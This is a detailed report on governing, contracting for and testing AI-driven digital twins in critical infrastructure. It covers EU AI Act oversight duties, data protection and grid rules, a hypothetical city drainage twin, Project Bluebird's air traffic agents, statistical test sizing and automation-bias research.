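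In the invented city, these tests could lead to three different results for one drainage twin, even if the twin is AI and the city is a critical entity. Setting pump speeds is outside the Act unless a failure could hurt people. Opening the overflow gate is more likely to be inside if the river supplies drinking water. Forecasts used to close the underpass concern road traffic, and the Commission lists a similar system that links water levels to lock management. The Act classifies systems rather than single commands, so one high-risk use would probably make the high-risk duties apply to the whole twin unless the city split it up. If a failure could injure someone, the city's safest course is to put those duties into the contract, whatever its lawyers conclude about the definition.

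### The dates, and the risk of converting a planning model

The European Union has postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products under separate EU safety laws begin on 2 August 2028. A system already in service when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that connects a twin now could run it for more than three years without meeting the oversight rules. A private water company that never significantly changed its twin might have no deadline.

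One reason for the delay is a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A city drafting a tender in December 2026 cannot ask for a certificate against a finished European standard on human oversight, so it has to describe the controls it wants.

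A milder duty already applies to every AI system, high-risk or not. Article 4, as amended by the Omnibus, requires providers and users to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with the system.

A city may take on much heavier duties by connecting a model that it bought for planning. Under Article 25, a user who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the duties of a manufacturer, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The original supplier must then cooperate, which under the Omnibus includes providing enough documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The supplier has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A clause like this in a software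 licence could therefore leave a city legally responsible for a model while giving it no right to information about the model's limits. The city's lawyers should check for such a clause before engineers connect the model to the signal controllers.

### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

The Act divides oversight between the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the provider's current duties. The right-hand column below applies them to the drainage twin.

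| Clause | What the provider must make possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | A screen shows each pending gate command and the water levels behind it |
| 14(2) | Oversight reduces risks in normal use and in foreseeable misuse | The design allows for an operator who leaves the twin running in an untested storm |
| 14(3) | Measures fit the risk, the autonomy and the setting; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | The supplier builds the stop control and specifies a second operator for storms |
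| 14(4)(a) | Overseers understand the system's abilities and limits and can spot anomalies | Operators know the heaviest storm in the tests |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers stay aware of automation bias | Training includes cases in which the twin was wrong |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Each forecast has an error range |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The operator can refuse to open the gate, or close it again |
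| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or stop the system, which halts in a safe state | The pumps return to their water-level rules |
| 14(5) | Two people verify certain biometric identifications | Not relevant to pumps |

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so a twin that acts while somebody watches can comply. The duties in 14(4) also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so how they apply to a twin that acts within seconds is open to dispute. The clause on stopping needs particular care in infrastructure because stopping equipment can be unsafe, as when a pump is shut off during a storm. The supplier and the city must therefore agree what the equipment will do after a stop.

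A provider can give operators the means to intervene but cannot give them permission. A city could buy a twin with an excellent stop button and still discipline the operator who pressed it. The European Commission's *Article 26* addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also:

- follow the provider's instructions, and make sure that any input data under their control are relevant and representative;
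- monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, and tell the provider and the regulator;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months;
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

Public authorities must check that the system is registered, which for critical infrastructure means in a national register rather than the EU database. For critical infrastructure systems, unlike other Annex III systems, the Act does not require public authorities to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, and it does not give people affected by a decision a right to an explanation of it.

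In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe the division of responsibility for automation bias between provider and deployer as asymmetric. The provider must enable operators to be aware of the bias but does not control how many alarms one person handles at 3 a.m. The deployer controls staffing, and Article 26 requires it to provide "support" but does not define the term. Whether this oversight works in practice depends heavily on how the deployer designs the operator's job.

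IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that organisations often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It lists better evidence, none of which a job title in a contract provides: a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

### Decisions about people

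Data protection law already applies, whether or not the software is AI. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A public body will usually need to rely on an authorising law.

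Setting a pump's speed is not a decision about a person, so Article 22 does not cover it. An evacuation order for a whole street, however serious, may also fall outside it if the twin selects the street from water levels and uses no personal data. Article 22 could more easily apply to an electricity twin that uses smart-meter readings to choose which homes to disconnect for two hours when a local grid is overloaded. That choice uses each household's data and affects the people who live there.

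Having a person sign the list may not stop the decision from counting as automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. By analogy, if a utility's staff routinely follow the twin's list, producing that list could itself be an automated decision.

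In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. An officer who approves 200 disconnections in one minute spends 0.3 seconds on each home on average, which would be hard to defend as meaningful involvement. Approving the rule for selecting homes a month earlier may not count either, because the test concerns involvement in taking the decision itself.

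The UK now permits most significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. These could affect the disconnection twin, because a utility needs health data to spare people who depend on medical equipment at home. The general safeguards also work better for a refused permit than for a power cut, because a two-hour disconnection is over before a resident can contest it. Human involvement can protect residents only if the utility arranges it before the power is cut, for example by having an officer check the homes on the list that have medical needs.

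### The United States and the grid operators' authority

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern US federal agencies' use of AI. The memorandum classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety, and it presumes that AI used in safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure is high-impact. As in the EU's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself exempt a system from this category. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, operator training, human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable, and a way for people to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

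The memorandum would cover a federal agency that connected a twin to its own dams. It does not bind the cities, counties and private utilities that run most local drains, signals and power lines, although they could copy the list into their own policies.

Industry-specific rules can go further. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the high-voltage grid, and a law that Congress passed after the 2003 blackout made them enforceable in the United States. One standard, TOP-001, requires each transmission operator, the organisation that runs part of the grid, to act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by issuing Operating Instructions to others. Generators and local distributors that receive an instruction must comply unless they physically cannot or doing so would breach safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, and they must tell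 the operator if they cannot comply. Another standard, PER-003, requires the operator's real-time staff to hold a NERC certificate.

NERC's rules go further than general AI law in several ways. They give an operator authority over other companies' equipment, while Article 26 of the AI Act gives an overseer authority over the AI system. TOP-001 also requires operators to act, whereas the AI Act requires that people be able to intervene. Under the same standard, control room staff must have authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of their own monitoring and control equipment, so a software team is not supposed to take a tool offline without asking the person relying on it. NERC's rules apply regardless of how the software works, so no one has to decide whether an optimiser counts as AI.

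NERC defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel. Under that definition, a message that a twin sends to a power station without an operator's involvement would not be an Operating Instruction, and the station would have no duty under TOP-001 to obey it. An operator who adopted the twin's proposal and issued it as a command would create the duty. The NERC standards do not cover most local distribution networks, and they have no equivalent of the clauses on automation bias and interpreting output in Article 14 of the AI Act. A city can take the design requirements from the AI Act and the operator's authority from the NERC standards.

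### Writing the allocation

Suppose the invented city hires a contractor to host and maintain its drainage twin. When the city allocates the powers below, it should name a person and a deputy for each, because a committee cannot respond quickly enough during a storm.

| Power | Holder | Limits on the power |
|---|---|---|
| Own the service | Head of drainage | Answers for the decision register and cannot pass this to the contractor |
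| Switch the twin on | Head of drainage, after the assurance engineer has signed the test results | One decision category at a time; the contractor has no power to do it |
| Supervise a shift | The operator named on the rota | May stop a command or the whole twin without asking; may not widen the envelope |
| Restart after a stop | The operator if the cause is known; otherwise the head of drainage | The reason goes on record before the restart |
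| Change the model | The city's model manager, on a proposal from the contractor | No changes during a storm warning, except to return to an earlier version |
| Check the arrangement | The assurance engineer | Reports to the city's chief executive and not to the head of drainage |

The power to restart the twin is easy to forget, but if the contractor can restart it remotely, an operator who stops it at 2 a.m. may find it running again ten minutes later. The separate checker has a parallel in the EU code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities these companies must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code does not apply to a city's drains, but the distinction between owning a risk and giving assurance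 about it is just as useful there. A head of drainage who promised savings from the twin should not be the only judge of whether it is ready.

The supplier's side belongs in the contract, where the city should secure at least these terms:

- Access. City staff can disconnect the twin from their own control room, without the contractor's network, password or consent.
- Documents. The contractor hands over the technical documentation, the known limitations and failure modes, and a copy of the model that the city or an independent tester can run. It also waives any clause that forbids high-risk use.
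- Logs. The twin copies its logs to storage that the city controls as it writes them. Article 26 covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a city that leaves them on the contractor's servers may have little to keep.
- Model changes. The contractor gives notice of every change, including new training data, settings and third-party components, with test results and a way to return to the previous version.
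- Payment. The contractor loses no money when an operator stops the twin, and the operator's department pays no charge.
- Exit. If the contract ends or the contractor fails, the city receives the model, its settings and its data in a form that another firm can use.

Six months is too short a time to keep drainage logs, because the city would have deleted the records of an October storm by May, before it could compare them with the next autumn's storms. It should ask for at least two years, subject to data protection limits if the logs identify people.

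The access term matters because the contractor may take hours to respond. Suppose the contractor promises to answer an urgent call within four hours, which is common enough for office software. In that time the twin would update 48 times and send 1,152 settings to the pumping stations. If the contractor alone could disconnect the twin, the operator would be unable to stop any of them. With a switch in the control room, the operator could return the stations to their water-level rules at once and call the contractor afterwards.

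The city should also decide who is the deployer, which the AI Act defines as whoever uses the system under their own authority. If the contractor's staff supervise the night shift, the city and the contractor may each assume that the other has trained them. The contract should state that the city is the deployer and that anyone on shift, whoever employs them, takes instructions from the head of drainage.

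### When several agencies share one model

Other organisations may start using a city's twin because a good model of water levels is useful outside the drainage department. Suppose that the regional road authority uses the model for its own underpass and alerts its duty officer when the forecast depth reaches 30 centimetres. Later the drainage team finds that the model overestimates levels at its pumping stations, and its model manager approves a correction that subtracts 10 centimetres throughout the network. This corrects the forecasts for the stations but makes those for the underpass too low. In the next storm, the model forecasts 25 centimetres at the underpass when the water will reach 35, so the officer receives no alert. This can happen even though everybody has followed the drainage department's procedure, because it covers only the department's own decisions.

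Agencies that share a model can also have different legal duties. If the road authority is a designated critical entity and the city is not, the draft EU guidelines could make the same software high-risk for the road authority but not for the city. The road authority would then be responsible for monitoring and suspending a model that the city's contractor may change at any time. Its contract with the city would have to give the road authority notice of changes and the right to refuse them for its own outputs.

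If the drainage operator disconnects the twin because the pumps are behaving oddly, the road authority might also lose its forecasts in the middle of a storm. The designers should provide one control that blocks commands to the pumps and another that marks the forecasts as suspect but leaves them visible. The operator who uses either control must have a number to call at each agency that relies on the twin.

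Agencies that share a model still have separate legal powers. At Osong, the district received the request to act but the province had the authority to close the road, and a better forecast would not have corrected this mismatch. The agencies need a joint agreement that lists, for each output of the model, who relies on it, who must approve a change to it, and who has the legal power to act on it. For urgent cases, the agreement can follow the grid standards by naming one duty officer whose instruction the others will follow unless it is unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible, and by requiring anyone who cannot comply to say so immediately.

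## Testing whether the twin is accurate enough to act on

In the invented city, the head of drainage cannot switch the twin on until the assurance engineer has signed the test results. The contractor will probably offer results from the planning model, which the city may have used successfully for years. Those results are weak evidence that the model is ready for control, because the same model has to meet higher requirements for control than for planning.

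### Why a good planning model can be a bad controller

Planners mostly compare options, and many errors cancel out in a comparison. Suppose the drainage model puts every water level 20 centimetres too high. A planner testing two pipe sizes gets peak levels of 2.6 and 2.3 metres, when the true figures are 2.4 and 2.1. The larger pipe still lowers the peak by 30 centimetres, so the planner makes the right choice. Now suppose the same model controls a gate that opens when the forecast passes 2.5 metres. In a storm that will raise the water to 2.4 metres, the model forecasts 2.6, and the gate releases sewage into the river unnecessarily.

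Planning can also tolerate rare failures. A model that is right in 98 storms out of 100 will usually rank two designs correctly. But if the two storms it gets wrong are the heaviest, a gate that relies on the model will fail in the conditions the city built it to handle.

Planners can wait for missing data, but a twin used for automated control during a storm has to produce an answer at its next five-minute update, even if a level sensor stopped reporting 15 minutes ago.

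NAV CANADA, which manages Canadian airspace, already uses a twin for daily capacity planning at cruising altitudes. If that twin overestimates afternoon traffic, a controller may have less work than planned, but a similar error in a twin that instructed aircraft could put two of them on the same path.

### What to measure

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS (which runs most of the UK's air traffic control), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It has published an unusually full account of how to test a twin for such work. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) defines accuracy as how closely the twin matches measured data. If the drainage twin forecasts 2.4 metres and the sensor reads 2.5, the error is 10 centimetres.

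Fidelity is how realistically the twin represents the system, which depends on whether it includes everything relevant in enough detail and behaves plausibly. A drainage model without the overflow gate has poor fidelity, even if it is accurate on days when the gate stays shut. Bluebird's twin has similar gaps. It cannot yet represent holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed.

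Uncertainty is the range of outcomes that the available information leaves open. Air traffic controllers usually don't know how heavy an aircraft is or how quickly its pilot will respond. A model is well calibrated if its uncertainty estimates match what happens. If it gives 100 forecasts, each with a 95% range, about 95 of those ranges should contain the real value. If only 70 do, the model is overconfident. The ranges must also be narrow enough to use. A forecast of "between zero and four metres" would nearly always be right, but it would be too wide to act on.

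### The London airspace twin

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of the high-altitude airspace managed from the London Area Control Centre. The twin uses records of over 20 million flights since 2016 and a live feed, with radar positions about every six seconds. Researchers can select one block of airspace, called a sector, to simulate. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded or live paths. Once an aircraft comes under that sector's control, the twin calculates its movement, so an AI agent can give it instructions that the real pilot never received.

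The twin predicts climbs and descents by starting from BADA, a standard model that gives a single path for each type of aircraft. It corrects BADA's figures for thrust, drag and airspeed using patterns learned from past flights. To represent uncertainty, it draws many possible corrections from a probability distribution and solves BADA's equations for each, producing a range of plausible paths. It can also use the average correction to give one most likely path.

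Pepper and colleagues tested the most likely path on a week of traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in airspeed was 16.8 knots, against 23.0 for BADA. The average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, against 1,009 for BADA.

This is a clear improvement, but beating the standard model does not make the twin accurate enough for control. Controllers in this airspace must keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or five nautical miles apart horizontally. An error of 566 feet per minute that lasted two minutes would put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height. An agent that relies on these predictions has to allow for the full range of possible paths.

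The test was also easier than live operation. The week fell within the three months covered by the training data, so the result is little evidence of how the twin would perform in winter weather or after later changes in procedure. The researchers used a wind reconstruction that combines a weather model with observations collected at the time, whereas a live twin would have only a forecast.

### Bluebird's assurance case

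An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for that claim. Safety engineers have used assurance cases for decades, and the UK's aviation regulator recommends them. Keane and colleagues are building one for the Bluebird twin.

| Element | Purpose | Example from Bluebird |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | States what the case has to show | The twin has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses |
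| Context | Defines the terms and limits of the claim | The intended use is training and testing AI agents, in high-altitude airspace and in the training college's exercises |
| Strategy | Divides the argument into parts | Separate arguments for the data, the virtual airspace, the path predictions and the connection to AI agents |
| Property claim | States something specific enough to test | The predictions reproduce the real variety of descents by Boeing 737-800s |
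| Evidence | Supports the property claim | Simulated and real times to the bottom of descent differ by 31.8 seconds on one statistical measure |
| Assumption | States what the argument takes for granted | No fixed threshold marks a failure on this measure |
| Justification | Gives the reason for a choice | BADA gives only one path, so it cannot serve as a benchmark for variety |

The table shows where the case is unfinished. Without a pass mark, nobody can decide whether 31.8 seconds is good enough. As a starting point, Keane and colleagues consider whether the two distributions look similar and whether the model improves on its earlier versions. They do not yet claim the twin has been assured, and they describe the case as a map of the evidence the project still has to produce.

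The case also covers accuracy and fidelity but not safety. For live operations, Keane and colleagues would want stricter thresholds, a search for ways the twin could fail, and measures of bad outcomes rather than average ones. They also question whether anyone can assure the twin and an AI agent separately, because the two may behave differently together.

### Setting a threshold for each decision

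An acceptance threshold should start from the harm an error could cause. When Bluebird copied the training college's exercises into its twin, the instructors suggested that an aircraft could be out of place by up to half the separation standards (2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet) without changing which aircraft came into conflict. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 92.1% and 100% of aircraft stayed within these limits in the three exam exercises. The team checked the remaining aircraft by hand.

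That threshold is reasonable for an exam but would be dangerous in live control. If the twin's positions for two aircraft were each off by 2.5 miles in opposite directions, it could show them five miles apart when they were at the same point.

For the three drainage decisions introduced earlier, the city might set these thresholds:

| Decision | Harmful error | Threshold | If a sensor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
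| A: pump speeds | A low forecast floods a street before the next update | In at least 99% of rain events, every five-minute forecast is within 10 centimetres | The station returns to its fixed water-level rules |
| B: overflow gate | The twin misses an overfilled sewer, or proposes opening the gate needlessly | It misses fewer than 1 in 10 overfills, and at most 1 in 4 proposed openings is needless | The twin must pass the same test with any one sensor removed |
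| C: underpass and street | The duty officer gets the warning too late, or trusts it too much | The 90% range for depth, 40 minutes ahead, contains the true depth in 85% to 95% of cases | The screen marks the forecast as suspect |

Decision B needs two limits because a twin could avoid every missed overfill by proposing to open the gate in every shower. The gate also has its float switch, without which the limit on misses would be far too loose. If the twin missed 1 overfill in 10 and the switch failed 1 time in 100, both would fail in 1 overfill in 1,000. That holds only if the failures are independent, and debris that jammed the gate would make both fail.

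### Trials of Bluebird's AI agents

Agents can make bad decisions even with a good model, so Carvell and colleagues tested the agents separately. They adapted the exams that NATS trainees take after a five-month basic course, leaving out radio communication and human factors. Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not seen. An instructor graded each run, and a certified assessor then judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory, with a satisfactory result in every skill required to pass.

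Falcon, an agent that searches for efficient routes, took the exams in January 2025. Hawk, which follows rules drawn from expert interviews, took them in January and again in August after revisions.

| Agent and exam round | Skills passed | Skills failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

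The assessor noted that no aircraft came too close to another under either agent. Both agents still failed on safety because controllers must give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds slowly or no further instruction follows. For Hawk, the assessor listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. An automated test that counted only actual losses of separation would have given both agents full marks.

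Expert grading is also imprecise. When at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, the average rank correlation between them was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They agreed as much about the agents as about human trainees, but they still disagreed enough that it makes sense to use several graders.

In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for CANSO, the air navigation industry's trade association, Richard Cannon of NATS describes a "live trial" that the agents failed. They took the college's simulator exams in real time, apparently in the January round, with no live traffic involved. One agent could keep up only after the team limited how far ahead it planned, and it then failed because of poor long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon concludes that the design was sound and the problem was processing power. That distinction matters to the researchers,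 who can make the code faster, but a control room can't use a correct answer that arrives too late. A city should therefore test its twin on the computers, and within the time limits, that it will have in service.

### What became of the shadow trials

In shadow mode, a twin makes live decisions that engineers record but nobody carries out. Karp and Iannotta reported in *Aerospace America* that Bluebird planned such a trial for 2026. An agent would receive data on real flights through a one-way link and give instructions only to the digital copies of the aircraft. The researchers would then compare its performance with that of the controllers at Swanwick, where the London centre is based. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled one layer of airspace while human controllers handled the layer above. The Turing Institute called the results promising.

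Keane and colleagues still described the shadow trial as an aim in their paper, although the project already had its live data feed. In June 2026, NATS's *AAWG members stood together* (2026) described a demonstration of Bluebird to other European air traffic organisations but did not mention a shadow trial. The partners do not appear to have published a result by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the trial took place.

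Meanwhile, the twin is being used for less risky purposes. According to NATS (2026), a platform based on it helped assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025. The partners have also released an open-source version, Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC*, and are running a competition for building agents.

### Releasing the twin in stages

A twin should gain authority in stages, each testing something the previous one could not. The criteria below are for the city's pump speeds and use invented numbers. The assurance engineer signs off on each move to the next stage.

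| Stage | Entry | Exit to the next stage | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | The city has set aside 300 rain events that nobody used to build or tune the model | The model meets its threshold in all 300, using only data that had arrived by each moment | The contractor changes the model |
| Shadow mode | Live data reach the twin, which has no means of sending commands | In a year with at least 40 rain events, errors are no larger than in replay and the twin flags all late or missing data | Live errors exceed the threshold |
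| Recommendation | Operators have trained on cases in which the twin was wrong | For six months, operators reject every proposal that reviewers later judge unsafe | Operators accept an unsafe proposal |
| Approved action | A separate controller blocks forbidden commands, and operators have practised stopping the twin | For six months, the pumps carry out every approved command or report a fault | A command has an effect that nobody expected |
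| Limited automatic action | The head of drainage authorises two stations with spare capacity | After 90 days within the operating envelope, the city may add stations | The twin leaves its envelope, or the contractor changes the model |

No operator could review the settings for all 24 stations, so the city can run the recommendation and approval stages at just two stations, with an extra operator. That operator would have two and a half minutes to review each setting.

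The overflow gate would stop at approved action because the register requires a person's approval. The underpass and street would stop at an earlier stage, where the twin supplies forecasts but no commands.

Replay can make a twin look better than it is if engineers use cleaned-up archives, so the records should include the original gaps, delays and weather forecasts. Shadow mode then tests the live connection. Keane and colleagues propose software that warns when data are stale or traffic falls outside the conditions the twin was built for, and they suggest that an agent could then hand back control.

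*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study based on Bluebird, describes a hypothetical recommendation stage in which an agent proposes instructions for one sector and the controller decides whether to give them to pilots. A safety officer watches, and an oversight board can halt the trial. The software doesn't learn during the trial, so all the results apply to the same version. The case study acknowledges that there is no precedent for deciding when to start or stop such a trial. It also warns that a radar gap or an out-of-date flight plan could make the agent unreliable without this being obvious to the controller, which is a good reason to finish shadow mode first.

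### How many trials are enough

A perfect test record can still be compatible with a high failure rate. Suppose the twin has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

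p ≈ 3/n

After 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 10. Showing that it is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and below 1 in 1,000 about 3,000. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the city would then need about 470 trials to show a rate below 1 in 100. If the contractor fixes the fault, the repaired model needs fresh trials.

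The approximation breaks down for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. Each Bluebird agent completed three exam runs without losing separation. With three trials, the upper bound on the rate of losing separation is 63%, so the clean record alone is almost no evidence of safety. That figure also assumes the runs were a random sample, but training specialists designed the exercises. The assessor learned more from the six times Hawk failed to ensure separation than from the absence of losses. A city can similarly count the storms in which the water nearly overflowed as well as those in which it did.

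For testing pump speeds, one rain event across the whole network is a better trial than one update. The drainage twin makes 300 updates in 25 hours, and these could all come from one storm, with the same rain and the same faulty sensor. If the city has 60 rain events a year, engineers need five years of records to get 300 trials. Most of those events will be mild, so engineers should report the result for severe storms separately.

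Decision B is much harder to test. Suppose the city has records of six storms that overfilled the sewers, and the twin would have caught all six. The upper bound on its miss rate would still be 39%. At two such storms a year, the city would need another 12 years to reach the 30 storms required to show a miss rate below 1 in 10. Until then the twin has not met its threshold, and the city should keep both the operator and the float switch. It should not take the absence of a warning from the twin as assurance that the sewers will cope.

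### What simulation can add

Engineers can simulate many more storms than actually occur. Bluebird's twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so 300 half-hour exercises would take about three hours. Engineers can also simulate missing sensors, delayed data or two pumps failing together, and find faults that might otherwise take decades to appear.

However, simulated trials can't reveal an error that the simulator shares with the twin. If the drainage model omits a partly blocked culvert, 10,000 simulated storms will all flow through a clear one. The 3/n rule would then give a very low failure rate for a city without the blockage. The results also depend on which events are simulated. Pepper and colleagues still have to set up emergencies such as radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand, so their simulations contain only emergencies that somebody has thought of. When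 DARPA (2023), the US military's research agency, moved AI pilots from simulation to a real aircraft, its team found no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

A failure in simulation is therefore more informative than a success. If the twin mishandles a plausible simulated storm, the city has reason to delay releasing the twin, but handling thousands of such storms well does not replace real-world evidence.

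Experiments on the real system can improve the simulator. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) points out that a twin able to control equipment can collect data outside the range where its simulator is valid. The city could open the overflow gate briefly on a dry day, with an operator present, and compare the measured flow with the forecast. This would test the gate and that part of the model, but it wouldn't show how the whole network behaves in a storm.

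### Why agreement with operators is not enough

In shadow mode, the city should count missed gate openings and needless ones separately, rather than just measuring how often the twin agreed with the operators. Suppose the operators considered opening the gate 200 times in a year and opened it 10 times. A program that always kept the gate shut would agree with them in 190 cases, or 95%, but would miss all 10 openings.

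Operators can also be wrong, and a model trained on their past decisions may copy their mistakes. If the operators and the twin rely on the same faulty sensor, they will agree for the wrong reason. Operators who can see the twin's proposals may also defer to them (automation bias), which raises agreement further without making the operators or the twin more accurate. During shadow mode, operators should therefore decide without seeing the twin's output.

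Disagreement doesn't prove the twin is wrong either. Falcon scored lower on controlling partly because it tended to use highly optimised paths instead of the orderly techniques the college teaches. An unfamiliar solution may be safe, but it may also be harder for a person to supervise.

Decisions are hardest to judge when the twin and the operator chose differently, because the city can observe only what followed the operator's choice. If the operator opened the gate and the streets stayed dry, nobody can observe whether they would have stayed dry with it shut. Engineers can simulate the alternative, but they should use a separate model, since the twin's own model would tend to support its decision. Reviewers who don't know which choice came from the twin can then check both against the measured rain and water levels. They should review a sample of cases in which the twin and the operator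 agreed in the same way, to find any in which both were wrong.

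## Designing the operator's job so that supervision works

The overflow gate in the invented city stays shut until an operator approves the twin's proposal, so the city relies on the operator to notice when a proposal is wrong. As the twin improves, its mistakes become rarer and harder for the operator to catch, because people are bad at watching for rare faults in a system that usually works.

### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

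The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they can, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people do both jobs badly under these conditions.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a city installed the software because it can account for more factors than a person can, the operator can't check its calculations as it runs and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

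Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a water level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching an automated system, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and will usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. The operator also needs to know the system's current state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Psychologists call this understanding of what is happening and what will probably happen next "situation awareness".

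Automation can also hide faults. If one pump is slowly failing, the twin may run the neighbouring pumps harder, and the water level will look normal until those pumps reach their limits. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes and to fail obviously.

Automation bias can lead an operator to carry out a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the twin didn't flag it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey that found both errors in experts as well as novices. Training and instructions had not prevented either one, so a city can't rely on telling its operators to be careful.

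### How the loss grows with automation

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments to find out how automating more of a task affects people. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage, or if it also took over a later stage, such as by choosing an action as well as analysing information. For each experiment, the team ranked the conditions by degree of automation and calculated how closely that order matched their order on each result, from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order).

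| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work but left people less able to cope when the automation failed. The correlations measure how consistent this pattern was, not how large the losses were, so a city can't use them to estimate how many faults its operators would miss. The effect on workload was weak and fell just short of statistical significance.

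The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects an action. The correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep better track of the situation. If so, the risk begins when a twin starts to recommend actions, before anyone connects it to equipment.

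The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the team's table of results, only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and members of the same team ran both. Most of the 18 experiments used students, three used experts, and none trained people beforehand on automation failures. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple systems. The direction of the effect fits what Bainbridge described, but nobody can estimate its size in a real control room from these experiments.

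### Recent experiments on checking AI advice

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. People caught 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Similarly, an operator is more likely to notice an impossible pump speed than a plausible one that is wrong because a culvert is blocked.

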